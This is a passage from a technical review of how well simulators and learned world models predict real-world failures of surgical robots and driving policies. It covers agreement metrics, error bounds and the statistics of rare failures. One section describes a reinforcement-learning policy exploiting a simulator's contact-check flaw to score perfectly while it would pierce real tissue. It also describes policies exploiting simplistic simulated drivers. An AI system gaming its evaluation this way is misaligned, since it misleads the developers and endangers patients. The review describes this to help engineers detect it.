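Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. Their method still helps developers diagnose failures on real roads by letting them first check whether the policy fails on altered scenes in the simulator. The policy for the van in Madison had already done badly in new simulated towns, so it could have failed on unfamiliar real streets even without a reality gap.

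The retractor study doesn't show whether failures with new instruments came from the transfer to a real robot, because it tested those instruments only on the real robot. The full policy grasped an unfamiliar retractor with a similar flat shaft in 80% of trials, and one with a round handle in 58%. In most of the misses with the round handle, the gripper closed before it reached the shaft. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy underestimated the distance to the wider handle. If they are right, the policy would probably have made the same mistake with a simulated copy of that retractor.

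### Would a better simulator reveal the failure?

The answer depends on the cause, and a single failure may have several.

#### Appearance

The unmasked retractor policy and the camera-driven model car both failed because the images they received were unlike those they had learned from. The same mismatch at least partly explains why another policy retracted a silicone sheet in only half of its runs with real images. A simulator with more realistic images or more varied backgrounds would probably reveal many of these failures. The mixed-reality tests revealed them by using real images.

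A simulation that leaves out the vision system cannot reveal that system's errors, however realistic the graphics are. The simulated retractor tests used an exact outline of the instrument, so they could not show what happens when the real arm's vision network picks out the wrong object. To test for this, developers have to include the network in the tests and give it real or very realistic images.

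#### Contact and deformation

Simulators usually simplify contact to save time, for example by treating two touching surfaces as a few points with a fixed friction coefficient. In reality, materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a surface can alternately stick and slip. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot whose policy was trained on the simplified version may let objects slip out of its grip.

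A simulator with deformable tissue could have shown some of the lost retractions, because it could compute how far the tissue moves when the retractor shifts by 8 mm. But tissue differs between patients, so the simulator could show that a grasp is risky over a range of plausible tissues but could not predict what will happen in a particular patient.

#### Actuation and delay

Engineers can measure how a machine responds to commands, so a better simulator can reveal most of these failures. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, Amano and Azumi (2026) simulated an electric wheelchair, but the simulated version slid sideways too easily in turns. They corrected this through system identification, using recordings of real drives. On a figure-of-eight not used for tuning, the average path error fell from 85 cm to 11 cm. A policy trained in a virtual copy of a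 corridor then steered the real wheelchair around a cardboard box in that corridor, the only one they tested.

The timing also differed. In training, the wheelchair's policy waited for each new simulated image. On the real wheelchair, it acted ten times a second on the latest image available, even if that image was old. A wheelchair moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in 0.1 seconds, so an image that old shows the view from 10 cm back. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in the same time. Developers can reproduce such delays in a simulator if they measure them.

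Measurements go out of date as the machine changes. Stocco and colleagues recharged their model car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, because a lower voltage made it drive worse. Simulators rarely model batteries, so a simulated car usually drives as if its battery never runs down. A machine's response can also vary with its position, as the joint errors of the da Vinci Research Kit do.

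#### Other people's behaviour

Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy may learn to exploit the simple way simulated people react. For example, if simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the policy may learn to cut in.

Changing the behaviour in the simulator can expose such habits. In one Fail2Drive scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the test car's right of way. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary car, two of the systems had noticeably more collisions, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles drive like that. This kind of test works only for behaviour that developers think to include. People's reactions to the robot itself are especially hard to simulate, because nobody can record them until the robot is in use. In the retractor trials, the surgeons simply held the instrument in place while the arm approached. The system had no separate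 software to monitor for collisions if a surgeon moved during an operation.

#### Exploiting simulator errors

Reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator flaw that no programmer has noticed. Suppose a policy is trained to move a simulated instrument to a target behind a sheet of tissue 1 mm thick, and loses points if the instrument touches the sheet. The simulator checks for contact 500 times a second. If the tip moves faster than 0.5 m/s, it can be in front of the sheet at one check and behind it at the next, so the simulator registers no contact. Training would favour a fast, straight stab. The policy would get a perfect score in simulation and pierce the tissue on a real robot.

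More tests in the same simulator would only confirm the perfect score. Shorter time steps, or a method that checks the whole path between steps, would reveal this error. A developer who doesn't know which error to look for can run the policy in a second simulator with different physics code, since a trick that depends on a flaw in one program is less likely to work in another. Stocco and colleagues similarly recommend using several virtual copies of a car with different strengths and weaknesses. Watching the simulated runs also helps, because a stab through tissue looks wrong even when the score is perfect.

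Developers can also design the simulator to expose poor grasps and approaches. Wang and colleagues gave the gripper pads unrealistically low friction so that a badly aligned grasp would slip. They also let the simulated hand give way when the robot pushed the retractor, because a rigid hand would have hidden a clumsy approach. Only 5.9% of the 216,000 candidate grasps passed their physical checks. Their policy learned from demonstrations rather than trial and error, but without these checks the demonstrations could have relied on grasps that work only in simulation.

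#### Situations that nobody simulated

More accurate physics or graphics can't reveal a failure in a situation that is missing from the tests. Four of the seven driving systems in Fail2Drive did well overall on CARLA's standard scenarios, but some of them depended on familiar cues such as cones and warning signs. Fail2Drive exposed this weakness with different roadworks, without making the simulator more realistic. For this kind of failure, a wider range of scenarios may help more than a more accurate simulator.

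Developers can collect ideas for tests from crash reports, near misses and recordings of real operation, or use software to search for combinations of conditions that make the policy fail. But Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that no set of tests can cover every rare situation. Developers will discover some only when a real machine encounters them. Robotaxi companies have recalled their software after discovering problems this way.

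## Can a simulator predict how a system will perform in reality?

Developers use simulated tests to predict three things about a real machine: which of two policies will perform better, how often a policy will succeed, and how often it will fail dangerously. Each is harder to predict than the one before. Suppose two suturing policies succeed in 90% and 70% of attempts on a real robot but in 60% and 40% in a simulator. The simulator ranks them correctly, but both of its success rates are 30 percentage points too low. The rates also don't show whether the failures were dropped needles, which cause a short delay, or torn blood vessels.

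A simulator that ranks policies correctly is enough for a developer choosing which policy to try next on the robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, aimed only for such a ranking. They ran the same policies on two common robot arms and in simulated copies of the set-ups, over about 1,500 runs, and compared the results. They write that a simulator will always be an imperfect proxy for reality and that they don't intend to replace real tests. A safety claim needs more than a ranking, because the better of two policies may still be dangerous.

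### Measuring agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated success rate, and $N$ the number of policies. Researchers commonly report three measures of how well the real and simulated rates agree.

The **Pearson correlation** $r$ measures how closely the points $(R_i, S_i)$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

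It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that simulated rates rise exactly in line with real ones.

**Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced, measures errors in ranking. For each policy, it finds the misordered pair with the largest real difference in performance, then averages these differences:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

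The term in square brackets is 1 if the simulator ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives an MMRV of 0.

**Mean bias error** is the average of $S_i - R_i$. A positive value means that the simulator is too optimistic.

The table applies these measures to three imaginary policies and two imaginary simulators.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Correlation | MMRV | Bias |
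|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 90% | 80% | 30% | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 80% | 90% | 40% | 0.94 | 0.07 | +0.03 |
| Simulator 2 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 1.00 | 0 | −0.33 |

Simulator 1 has a high correlation and almost no bias, but a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong policy. Simulator 2 ranks the policies perfectly but predicts only half the real success rate for each one.

Li and colleagues proposed MMRV because correlation can mislead. Correlation is lower when simulated and real rates don't follow a straight line, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. It also depends on which policies the researchers include. If they all perform about equally well, ordinary variation between runs can change the correlation drastically, whereas one very poor policy can make it high. But MMRV can never exceed the real difference between the best and worst policies, so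 a low value means little when the policies all perform similarly.

### Surgical policies in a world model

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* reports all three measures for a surgical robot. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Cosmos-Predict2, NVIDIA's general video model, on two sets of recordings. One set contained about 13 hours of needle handling and knot tying on a suture pad, and the other about 18 hours of gallbladder removal on pig tissue outside the body. Both sets paired video with the instruments' recorded movements.

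The resulting world model takes one image and the next 12 movements, and generates the next 12 images. The policy takes the last of these images and outputs the next movements, and the cycle repeats.

#### The suture-pad tasks

The researchers trained three policy networks and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave six policies to compare. Each policy attempted each of four tasks ten times on a real dVRK. For each real attempt, the researchers then started the world model from the first camera image and ran the same policy in it three times, with different random numbers. This produced 240 real attempts and 720 simulated ones.

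Two people and an automatic classifier judged the simulated videos. The researchers had trained the classifier on 2,310 labelled clips to recognise completed tasks and physical anomalies, such as a gripper passing through an object. It counted a run as a success only if the robot completed the task before any anomaly appeared. The classifier agreed with the human judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

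| Task | Correlation, human scoring | Correlation, classifier | MMRV, human scoring | MMRV, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the needle | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Handing it to the other arm | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Passing it through the pad | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Tying a knot | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| All four tasks | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the correlations pool all 24 pairs of success rates, and the MMRV values are averages over the tasks.

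Pooling can inflate the correlation that the researchers call strong, because pooled results correlate more if the simulator merely reflects that some tasks are easier than others. A developer choosing between policies for one task needs the correlation within that task, and six policies are too few to establish it. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.96. The real success rates are also imprecise, since each comes from only ten attempts.

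The world model overestimated the policies' success rates by an average of 14 percentage points with human scoring and 15 with the classifier. In some videos, for example, a badly aligned needle snapped into the gripper. The researchers attribute such errors to gaps in the training data. The time limits may also have contributed, since policies had one minute per task on the robot but 75 or 100 seconds in the world model (750 or 1,000 steps at ten steps a second).

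#### Why the model needs to see failures

The researchers first trained the world model only on successful attempts, and it often showed success where the real robot failed. They then recorded failed attempts and added them to the training data. The average bias, measured with human scoring, fell from 33 percentage points to 14.

Training on failed episodes improved the ranking much less. The average MMRV fell only from 0.15 to 0.13, and for knot tying the model trained without failures had the higher correlation, 0.92 against 0.84. The failed episodes mainly improved the predicted success rates, since a model trained only on successful needle pickups has little basis for generating a video of a dropped needle.

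#### The gallbladder tasks

For gallbladder removal, the researchers tested one policy, a version of SRT-H that uses only endoscope images. They took the real-world results from the earlier SRT-H study.

| | First clip | Third clip | Cutting the duct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 9 |
| World model | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 9 |

The study doesn't report correlation, rank violation or bias for these tasks, and a single policy can't be ranked. The totals are close, but seven successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 97%. The researchers call the results exploratory.

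Two features of the test also make it a poor guide to dangerous failures. The gallbladder recordings included successes and recoveries but no failed episodes, and leaving out failed episodes had more than doubled the bias on the suture pad. The researchers ran each trial three times in the world model, had two people judge each run, and counted the trial as a success if more than half of the six judgements were favourable. A trial could therefore count as a success even if the policy cut the wrong duct in one of the three runs.

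### What Cosmos-H-Dreams has yet to show

Cosmos-H-Dreams is a faster surgical world model, which generates about 160 images a second so that a person or policy can control it live. NVIDIA's announcement of *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* in July 2026 listed what the company still had to test:

- whether the instrument tip reaches the commanded position and angle;
- whether the gripper opens and closes correctly;
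- whether the scene stays still when the robot does;
- whether different actions from the same starting point lead to different outcomes;
- how far the simulation drifts over a long run;
- whether simulated and real policy outcomes agree.

The technical report on *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, published in August, gives results for the last item. On the four suture-pad tasks, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and the MMRV was 0.23, both worse than for the slower Cosmos-Surg-dVRK. The correlations were 0.67 for picking up the needle and 0.77 for passing it through the pad, but −0.39 for the handover and −0.24 for knot tying. On the last two tasks, policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. NVIDIA links these failures to scenes with thin, overlapping structures. For example, when a thread crosses over itself, Cosmos-H-Dreams may generate the wrong shape.

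The bias also changed direction, from 15 points too high in the older model to 12 points too low in the newer one. A developer therefore can't measure the bias of one world model and subtract it from the results of the next, even when both come from the same company and were trained on the same suturing data.

The August report also measured drift, which longer training clips reduced but did not eliminate. All its measurements come from suturing on a pad, and the tests of image quality used only 12 recorded episodes. NVIDIA has not yet validated the system on clinical procedures or shown that data generated with it improve a policy on a real robot.

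### World models outside surgery

Some world models for general-purpose robots score much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each with 90 real sessions. However, the world model received the sequence of actions from each real session and generated a video of the result. The policy did not react to the generated images, so errors in them could not change what it did next. The surgical test was harder because the policies did react to generated images.

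An accurate average can also hide errors in individual runs. If a simulator predicts success for ten runs that fail in reality and failure for ten that succeed, its overall success rate is still exactly right. *WorldLine* (2026) tested how well videos from several world models predicted the outcomes of individual runs. The best model was right 74% of the time on average.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reports tests in which existing world models often showed a robot completing a task after it had missed its grasp. They did this most where the true success rate was low, so the errors don't cancel out, and poor policies look better than they are. Further training reduced the average error in the success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but this error was measured against another simulator rather than a real robot.

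A simulator that agrees well with reality on one set of policies may not do so on the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Physics-based simulators can also misrank policies, as the retractor study showed.

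### A physics-based tissue simulator for screening policies

*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (Oh, Yee and colleagues, 2026) describes a finite-element simulator that researchers at Seoul National University Hospital built from a one-minute recording of a rabbit's abdominal organs, made with a camera that also measures depth. Two simulated robot arms operate on the organs through 6 mm openings. The researchers intend the simulator for screening policies before animal tests.

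Researchers tested whether the simulated tissue moved like real tissue. The visible surfaces of the rabbit organs matched the recording to within about 1.4 mm. The researchers then repeated in the simulator six recorded movements in which a surgeon lifted the appendix. One run became unstable. In the other five, points along the simulated appendix were typically 11.8 mm from where they should have been. This was more accurate than assuming that the appendix didn't move (14.2 mm), but less accurate than ignoring deformation and assuming that every point moved exactly with the grasper (5.9 mm).

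Changing the stiffness of the appendix from 6 to 192 kilopascals made almost no difference to the error. Oh and colleagues suspect that the error came from the attachments that hold the appendix in place, which the camera could not see.

The simulator can't predict some of the failures that matter most in surgery. When it relied on friction to hold the tissue, the grasper lost the tissue in all 15 trials, so the researchers programmed the simulator to attach the tissue to the jaws once they closed on it. The grasp then held in 13 of 15 trials. But this rule doesn't model slipping, tearing or jaw pressure, so a policy that grips too hard or too loosely gets the same result as a careful one.

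The success rate also depends heavily on how the researchers define success. To pass the cutting stage, a policy had to close the cutter past a set threshold. When they rescored 576 runs with thresholds from strict to lenient, the number of passes ranged from 0 to 62. Only 5 of 522 demonstrations met the strictest threshold.

Oh and colleagues do not claim that the simulated tissue is biologically accurate. They used the simulator to choose a policy configuration for a companion study, but they do not claim that simulated and real rankings correlate. They tested how tissue moves, whereas Cosmos-Surg-dVRK tested the outcomes of whole tasks. Engineers can use an error in millimetres to correct the physics, but not to predict how many operations will succeed.

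### Predicting dangerous failures

None of the surgical tests above counted harmful failures separately. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted them separately for a robot arm doing household tasks. It set a safety rule for each task, such as not knocking anything over, and used software to check for violations at every step of the simulation.

Success did not guarantee safety, as the robot broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of successful simulated runs, depending on the policy. Two policies each completed about 32% of their tasks, but the robot broke a rule in 24% of runs with one and 18% with the other. Policies with no training on these tasks looked safe in about 80% of runs, largely because the robot often never touched anything.

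The researchers then tested three policies on a real arm in two kinds of task, under familiar and altered conditions. Each of the 12 combinations had 30 simulated and 30 real runs. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but 0.09 for rates of safety violations. The simulator also ranked the policies correctly by how often they completed a task safely. But of six comparisons in which one policy broke the rules more often than another in simulation, only two had the same result on the real robot.

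With only twelve combinations, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.6. The real and simulated scenes matched only approximately, and a person judged safety on the real arm while software judged it in the simulator. Peng and colleagues therefore call this an initial study. It is still a direct example of a simulator that predicts success well but danger poorly.

The simulator did show what kinds of accident to expect. One policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. Engineers can use this kind of finding to fix a policy even if they don't know how often the accident will happen.

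Rare failures are hard to count in simulation because even a simulator with a small error rate can make more errors than there are failures. Suppose a policy injures tissue in 1% of real runs. One simulator reproduces 90% of these injuries but also shows an injury in 2% of the harmless runs. Its injury rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Another simulator reproduces half the injuries and shows none in the harmless runs, so its rate is 0.5%, half the true rate. Both simulators predict at least 97% of individual runs correctly, far more than the best world model in WorldLine.

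### Testing the realism of driving simulators

A driving simulator has to reproduce what the sensors detect and how other people behave, and developers can test the two separately. Some systems use a different program for each. For example, OmniDreams generates the sensor data while another simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics.

#### Sensor data

Engineers can test how realistic a simulator's sensor data is by recreating a recorded drive and comparing each simulated image or lidar scan with the real one. But simulated data can look realistic and still change what the driving software detects, so a more useful test runs the same detection network on both. If the network misses 5% of pedestrians in the real images and 1% in the simulated ones, the miss rate measured in simulation is only one-fifth of the real one.

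This test works only along the recorded route, because no real image exists for comparison once the simulated car leaves it. Similar outputs from the driving software also don't guarantee similar driving, as Stocco and colleagues showed with model cars.

#### Other road users

Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular simulators, including CARLA, still control other vehicles with simple rules or by replaying recorded movements. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a prominent benchmark for simulated road users whose behaviour is learned. Entrants receive the beginning of a recorded traffic scene and generate many versions of the next few seconds. The score depends on how probable the real speeds, distances and positions are, given the range of behaviour in those versions.

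A high score means that simulated traffic resembles ordinary traffic, but crashes often depend on unusual behaviour. Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s with a 20 m gap, and the one in front brakes hard. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after half a second, the gap shrinks by 7.5 m. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, the gap would have to shrink by 22.5 m, so the cars collide. A simulator can match the average reaction time and still produce too few crashes if it leaves out the drivers who react most slowly.

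Recordings also can't show how people would have reacted if the car had done something else. Rahmani and colleagues say that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address this problem, or how to keep long simulations stable and interactions consistent.

#### Agreement with real drives

The most direct test of a simulator is to run the same driving software through the same situation in simulation and on a real road or track. Waabi's realism score comes from such paired tests, but a simulator that matches reality closely on average can still be wrong by the few centimetres that separate a near miss from a collision.

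Lambertenghi and colleagues compared simulated and real failures directly in small-car experiments, and found that the simulator predicted some failures that didn't happen in reality and missed some that did. Engineers can make similar comparisons for some collisions involving full-size cars by using soft dummy vehicles and pedestrians on a test track, but they can't do so for the full variety of human behaviour on public roads.

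### How small errors add up

A mathematical bound shows how accurate a simulator would have to be to guarantee a failure rate. Suppose that, in every situation the policy can reach, the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. This means that no event at that step is more than $\varepsilon$ more likely in one world than in the other. Then the probabilities of a failure within $T$ steps satisfy

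$$|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \;\le\; T\varepsilon.$$

To see why, we can imagine running the policy in both worlds side by side. The random outcomes at each step can be matched so that the two runs stay identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The runs are therefore still identical after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and only runs that have separated can end differently.

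With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 300$ (30 seconds at ten steps a second), the simpler bound $T\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the more exact one is 0.26. A simulator that is 99.9% accurate at each step in this sense could therefore show no failures while the real robot fails in about a quarter of its runs. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a thousand over 300 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about three in a million.

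*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves that a closely related bound on expected reward can't be improved without further assumptions. The proof uses two worlds that reach the bound. In one, the system stays in a good state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at every step of falling into a bad state and staying there. A surgical equivalent would be a simulator without bleeding, used to test a robot that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rupturing a vessel at each step. After 300 steps, 26% of the real runs would include a rupture, compared with none of the simulated runs.

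#### Why the bound is usually loose

Most simulator errors are less harmful than the bound assumes. It treats the error as being as large as possible at every step and always pushing the run towards failure. In practice, many errors don't affect the outcome, some cancel out, and a good policy corrects small deviations.

Total variation also ignores the size of an error. If a simulator always places an instrument 0.01 mm from its true position, the simulated and real results never match exactly. The distance is therefore 1, its maximum, even though the error may be harmless.

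*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the bound that averages the error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, instead of taking the worst case. This helps when the simulator is inaccurate only in places the policy never goes. But the difference the bound permits still grows quickly with the length of the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a tighter analysis of the gap can't remove this dependence on task length, so progress has to come from better ways of training simulators.

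#### Why $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure

To estimate $\varepsilon$ directly, engineers would have to put the real system into the same state many times, apply the same action, and record how often each outcome follows. They can come close with a rigid block on a table, but they can't return tissue to its original state after pulling or cutting it, or repeat a traffic situation with the same people in the same frame of mind.

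Much of the state is also hidden. A camera doesn't show the tension inside an organ or whether a driver has noticed the car ahead, so two situations that look identical may develop differently. The worst-case bound also requires a limit on the error in every situation the policy can reach, including rare ones that nobody has recorded.

Engineers can measure errors in position or force more easily than total variation, but they can't convert those errors into total variation. For example, the 11.8 mm error in the simulated appendix gives no value for $\varepsilon$ and so no limit on the failure rate.

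## How much real testing does a safety claim need, and how much can simulation replace?

Engineers can rarely put a firm limit on a simulator's error, so a claim about a real failure rate has to rest at least partly on real trials. The rarer the failure, the more trials the claim needs. Engineers can reduce the work by making rare dangers common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards, or by using simulated runs to get more information out of each real trial.

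### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that a robot with a failure rate above 1% would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being that safe.

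The rule also assumes that the failure probability stays the same across trials. If the developer changes the software after a failure, the count strictly has to restart from zero, unless the developer can show that the earlier trials still apply to the new version.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate) to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

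*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even 10 million miles without a death would not rule out a rate of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate, at the same confidence level.

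A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, but it doesn't prove that the car is worse than a human driver. Demonstrating that the car is 20% better would take 5 billion miles, according to a RAND figure cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 55 deaths and a car that is 20% safer in about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by six or seven through chance, so a difference of 11 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. A car that really is 20% safer would pass this test only about half the time.

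*Automated Driving System Safety* argues that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crash counts are low. This objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, because the rule of three is derived directly from the probability of seeing no failures.

Developers can learn about injury rates much sooner than death rates because injuries are more common. US drivers caused about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a car matches that rate takes just under 4 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a few high-speed situations badly.

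Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before developers release autonomous cars. A company with a large commercial service can eventually accumulate enough miles, but only after the public has been sharing the road with its cars.

### A thousand operations without an injury

In gallbladder removal, the surgeon clips and cuts the small duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. A surgeon who mistakes one duct for the other can cut the main one, and the patient may then need major repair surgery. Commonly quoted rates of bile-duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal are around 0.2% to 0.5%. The table shows that small trials are far too small to measure a rate that low.

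| Procedures without an event | 95% upper bound on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matches the record of SRT-H, which completed the clipping and cutting stages in all eight trials on tissue outside the body. Eight successes are good evidence that the robot can do the task, but they are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in three procedures.

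To show that an injury rate is below 0.3%, researchers need about 1,000 operations with no injury. Many good robots would fail this test. A robot that injures the bile duct in 0.1% of operations, a third of that limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. If one injury occurs, researchers need about 1,600 operations in total.

#### Why the steps of an operation don't count as separate trials

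Counting each step of an operation as a separate test does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate for whole operations, which is the rate that matters to a patient. If each of the eight operations had ten steps, the robot would have 80 successes, and the rule would give an upper bound of 3.7% per step. But ten steps that each fail 3.7% of the time produce at least one failure in 31% of operations, the same bound that the eight operations gave.

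The bound of 3.7% per step is also too low, because the steps are not independent. They share the same anatomy, lighting, camera position and calibration. If the robot mistakes one duct for another at the start, it may place every clip on the wrong duct, and if the anatomy is unusually clear, every step is easy. When each operation has $m$ steps and the outcomes of steps within an operation have a correlation of $r$, a standard estimate of the number of independent trials is

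$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_{\text{steps}}}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

If a robot performs 80 surgical steps, ten on each of eight patients, and outcomes on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 steps provide about as much evidence as 15 independent ones. If the patient's anatomy entirely decided the outcome, they would provide only as much as eight.

A million simulated operations without an injury put the simulated injury rate below about 3 in a million. But all of them use the same model of tissue, and if that model doesn't include bleeding or tearing, more runs won't show how often either would injure a real patient.

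### Making rare crashes common

Even in a simulator, counting rare crashes directly takes a lot of computing. Importance sampling reduces the computing needed by making dangerous events more common in the simulation (*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, 2022) and then giving each resulting crash less weight.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in one of every 20 such cases. These cut-ins then cause 5 crashes per million encounters, and observing 50 crashes would take about 10 million simulated encounters. An engineer can instead make the sharp cut-in happen in one of every 10 simulated encounters, so that 10,000 encounters produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Because cut-ins are now 1,000 times more common than in reality, each crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The weighted rate is $50 \times 0.001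 / 10{,}000$, which is still 5 per million but takes 10,000 simulated encounters to estimate instead of 10 million.

In general, let $x$ stand for everything the other vehicles do in a test, $P(x)$ for its probability in ordinary traffic, and $q(x)$ for its probability in the altered traffic. If $A$ is a crash, then

$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A\mid x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

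The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered traffic can still produce every situation in which a crash is possible, but it can be imprecise if a few tests with very large weights dominate the result. This can happen in long tests because each test's weight is the product of one ratio for every decision another driver makes. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to almost 14,000. Earlier researchers therefore mostly applied the method to single manoeuvres, such as one lane change or one car following another.

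*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) extended this method to longer drives. The simulated vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle nearby will do something dangerous. Most moments in traffic involve no danger and would teach the network almost nothing, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the rest together. They rewarded the network for making the crash estimate less variable, rather than simply for causing crashes.

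In 400-metre tests on a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed about 20,000 times more often in the altered traffic than in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, including the rates for different types of crash. Bringing the margin of error down to 30% of the estimate took about 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in altered traffic. The number of tests fell by a factor of about 2,100 rather than 20,000 because the crashes had very unequal weights. By the report's figures, reaching this precision took about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic and about 290 in altered traffic.

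Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln car on two test tracks while it reacted to virtual traffic. With 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, they matched the precision of more than 20 million tests on each track in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues this work, using dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments.

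#### What the weights can't correct

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, by which they mean it has the same expected value as testing in their simulated ordinary traffic. They built that traffic from recordings of real driving and argue that its results can represent real-world safety. But they mainly modelled moving objects and the shape of the road, which are two of the six layers researchers use to describe driving conditions. The other four are signs and traffic rules; temporary changes such as roadworks; weather and light; and digital information.

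Suppose a car crashes once per million trips because other drivers cut in and ten times per million because low sun blinds its cameras, for a true rate of 11 per million. If the simulator models cut-ins but not low sun, importance sampling will give an estimate close to 1 per million, about an eleventh of the true rate, perhaps with an interval from 0.7 to 1.3. More computing will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

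Errors in the modelled events also affect the estimate. If sharp cut-ins are really twice as common as the recordings suggest, every weight for a cut-in crash is half what it should be. A better choice of $q$ reduces the number of tests, but only real observations can make $P$ more accurate.

### Combining real and simulated trials

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 real trials. Several recent methods try to get more information from such small samples by repeating each real trial in simulation and then running many extra simulated trials.

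Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 real trials (80%) and in 45 of 50 simulated copies of those trials (90%). The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. In 5,000 further simulated trials, the robot succeeds 86% of the time. Subtracting the 10 points gives an estimated real success rate of 76%. This is lower than the original 80% because the robot did better in the 50 simulated copies than in the 5,000 further trials, which indicates that the 50 real trials were easier than average.

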